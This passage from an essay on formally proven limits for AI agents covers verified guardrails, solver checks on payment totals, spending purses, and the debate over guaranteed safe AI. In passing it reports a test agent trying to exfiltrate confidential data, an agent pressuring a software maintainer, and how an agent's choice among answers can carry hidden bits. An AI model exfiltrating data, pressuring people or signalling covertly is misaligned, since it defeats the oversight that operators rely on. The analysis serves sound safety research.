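Dafny then translates the verified code into Python. The guarantee for the running program requires what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which is the same as complete mediation. If the agent's code could open a network connection without going through the framework, the theorem would still be true but wouldn't cover that connection. The proof also doesn't cover timing, concurrency or hardware faults, and the trusted base includes Dafny's compiler.

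Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. But in one case a correct proof guaranteed almost nothing. The agent was supposed to read only approved documents. The specification template had a list for tool calls but none for documents, and the model left the tool-call list empty. Dafny accepted that every listed tool call was approved because the list was empty, and no rule covered the documents. Three automatic quality checks missed the problem.

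This happened when the model could see the framework's source code. Without the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule did restrict what the agent could read. A plant's designer could make the same mistake by proving that every recorded valve command is safe in a model of the plant that records no valve commands.

### Checking totals with a solver

PocketFlow's rules limit the number of steps but not, for example, how much money an agent spends. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, check each action against a record of what has already happened. In their payment example, the record contains the total sent so far, a limit of 500 and the agent's privilege level, which is 1. Two rules must always hold:

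- The total sent never exceeds the limit.
- The limit stays at 500 unless the privilege level is at least 10.

The agent submits a structured request, and a fixed program translates it into a logical formula. A solver then looks for a contradiction between the formula, the record and the rules. Suppose the agent tries to send 600 in three payments of 200. The first two bring the total to 400. The third would bring it to 600, which is over the limit, so the solver finds a contradiction and the system refuses the payment. If the agent tries to raise the limit first, the privilege rule blocks that too.

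The safety proof is again by induction. A refused action leaves the record unchanged, and an accepted action leads to a state that satisfies the rules. The proof assumes that every action passes through the check and that no agent can alter the rules.

The proof also assumes that the formula describes exactly what the action will do, which is harder to ensure. If a bank adds a fee that the formula omits, the real total can exceed 500 while the recorded total doesn't. The formula must also allow only one value for the new total. The solver checks only whether the request and the rules can both be true, so if several totals were possible, it could use a safe one and approve an unsafe payment.

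In tests with five models, this check made no errors. A simpler check that evaluated each payment separately scored 50% with four of the models because it didn't account for small payments adding up. Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as statistical evidence.

They also tested the kind of rule Alice needed in her week of approvals. Under this rule, an agent that had read confidential data could no longer switch to the public network. In a single trial of 12 rounds, the model Kimi k2.5 read the data in round six, then tried and failed to get it out in the remaining rounds.

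Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system proves only that the agent obeys the written rules. If the designer forgets a rule, the agent can cause harm without breaking any.

### Three classes of harm

| Class of harm | Example at the plant | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Requires an object the agent can't reach | Opening the valve | An authority bound, for a run of any length |
| Adds up within a grant | Releasing a little gas many times | A limit on the total |
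| Depends on meaning or on what others do | A false report that persuades an operator to open the valve | Neither |

Harms that add up are easy to overlook, because every action can look acceptable. A cap of 100 pounds per payment still permits a million pounds in 10,000 payments. A purse of 1,000 pounds, like those in the electronic currency described earlier, limits the loss to 1,000 pounds however many payments the agent makes. Its invariant is:

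`amount spent + amount left = amount put in`

The limit lasts until someone refills the purse. If another program tops it up to 1,000 pounds every day, the agent can spend 365,000 pounds in a year. Whoever controls the refills sets the real limit, so the agent must not be able to trigger a refill. The budgets that L3M agents lend to their children raise the same problem.

A physical version of the purse would be a small tank. If the agent's valve connects only to a tank holding 50 litres, the agent can't release more than 50 litres until someone refills the tank. This limit holds as long as the tank doesn't leak and has no other supply, so it doesn't require a model of how the liquid flows. Preventing many physical harms does require a model of the physical process, however, because reactions already under way can build up pressure and heat.

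A limit on the total doesn't help if one small action can cause great harm. The purse limits how much money leaves the account but not what the money buys, and a single sentence may be enough to mislead an operator. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason. Their rules can test whether a file is inside a folder, but not whether a report is honest. The agent that pressured a software maintainer in the 2026 incidents also depended on another person's decision.

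### The case for proven limits

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of an AI more capable than any human, because such an AI still "can't do what's provably impossible". They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers to check a proof before they act. A short program can check a proof even if finding it took great ingenuity, and they cite a 300-line checker that works across mainstream mathematics.

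They support the argument with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that a computer has only finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be a way to make it behave unsafely, and a powerful AI may find it. The argument applies to a formal description of a machine, so it is more useful for a kernel, which engineers build to match its description, than for a vessel, which may corrode in a way nobody described.

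Dalrymple and colleagues make a broader proposal with three components: a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI's output against both. They argue that testing alone isn't enough, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but it shows that theory reduced failures, not that it can guarantee none.

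They also note that without a model of the world, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what the outputs cause. Their framework ranks world models by how much safety each would provide, and the top level uses no model because its specifications hold in every possible world. An authority bound comes close to that level because it doesn't cover events outside the machine, but this also means it can't express a requirement such as "nobody gets hurt".

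### Do the objections apply to authority bounds?

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argues that we shouldn't expect proofs of safety for machines such as DNA synthesisers, because predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body in molecular detail. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies to this and other objections in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*.

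Ammann's main reply is that a model can be useful without being exact. It might only put a temperature below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but a virus that passed it couldn't infect anyone. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, replies in a comment that it is "risible" to claim that such approximations are feasible without being too broad to be useful.

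That disagreement is largely settled for authority bounds. The take-grant calculation is this kind of approximation, and the seL4 proofs show that such an approximation can be narrow enough to separate a router from a network.

Omohundro's reply is to have a safety board list the permitted DNA sequences and a gatekeeper stop the machine from making any others. The proof would then only have to show that the machine makes no unlisted sequences, which is much closer to an authority bound. Biologists would still have to determine whether the listed sequences are harmless.

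Another objection is that nobody can measure the starting state of a human body or a city well enough to use it in a proof. Ammann answers that a model that allows many possible starting states doesn't need complete data. In a capability system, the starting state is a finite list of capabilities, and a program can compare it with the intended list.

Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. An authority bound doesn't depend on a theory of the whole physical world, but it does depend on its hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Customers also can't easily tell whether the machine they are using is the one the proof describes, especially if it belongs to a distant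 company. Both problems affect authority bounds as much as physical guarantees.

Some objections are to exaggerated claims. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification but argues that many papers "substantially over-claim". In the comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds also calls guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asks why anyone would plan to monitor a system that is guaranteed to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitoring because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate. In the plant, for example, a monitor could detect pressure rising faster than the model allows and hand control to a backup system.

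seL4 has been in use for years, so authority bounds aren't vaporware. But the complaint about exaggeration applies to anyone who describes a proof about references as a proof that an agent is harmless. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro were still hoping for models that could write proofs about software. Models have since written the PocketFlow proofs, but the empty list shows that people still need to check what a proof is about.

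### Safety and usefulness

An agent that can reach nothing harmful may also be unable to do valuable work. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of provable safety discuss only well-understood, closed domains when they argue that it is feasible, but AI in general when they argue that it is urgent. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. She expects it to work for electrical grids and supply chains, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of work.

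Some valuable work needs almost no authority. Ammann suggests accepting an AI's answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then communicate at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to. Finding the prime factors of a large number works this way if the AI must list them in order. But most tasks have many acceptable answers. If 1,000 valve schedules are equally good, the agent's choice among them can carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), and a written report can carry far more.

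For tasks that require action, how much the limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on how well its interface fits the job. Moon and Varshney point out that a narrow set of actions gives a strong guarantee, while a general command such as a shell guarantees only that the agent can do no more than the shell allows. L3M's agents solved fewer tasks without a shell. At the plant, an agent that can only choose a target pressure between 6 and 8 bar may save nearly as much energy as one with full control of the valve. But it can't deal with a fault that requires a different procedure, so a person has to be available to handle those faults.

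The trade-off is hardest to avoid when an agent's job is to give advice. The plant's owner pays for reports because operators will act on them, and a false report reaches the operators the same way as a true one. The designer can still use an authority bound to protect the evidence. If the agent can read the pressure gauge but can't change what it displays, an operator can check the report against the gauge before opening the valve.
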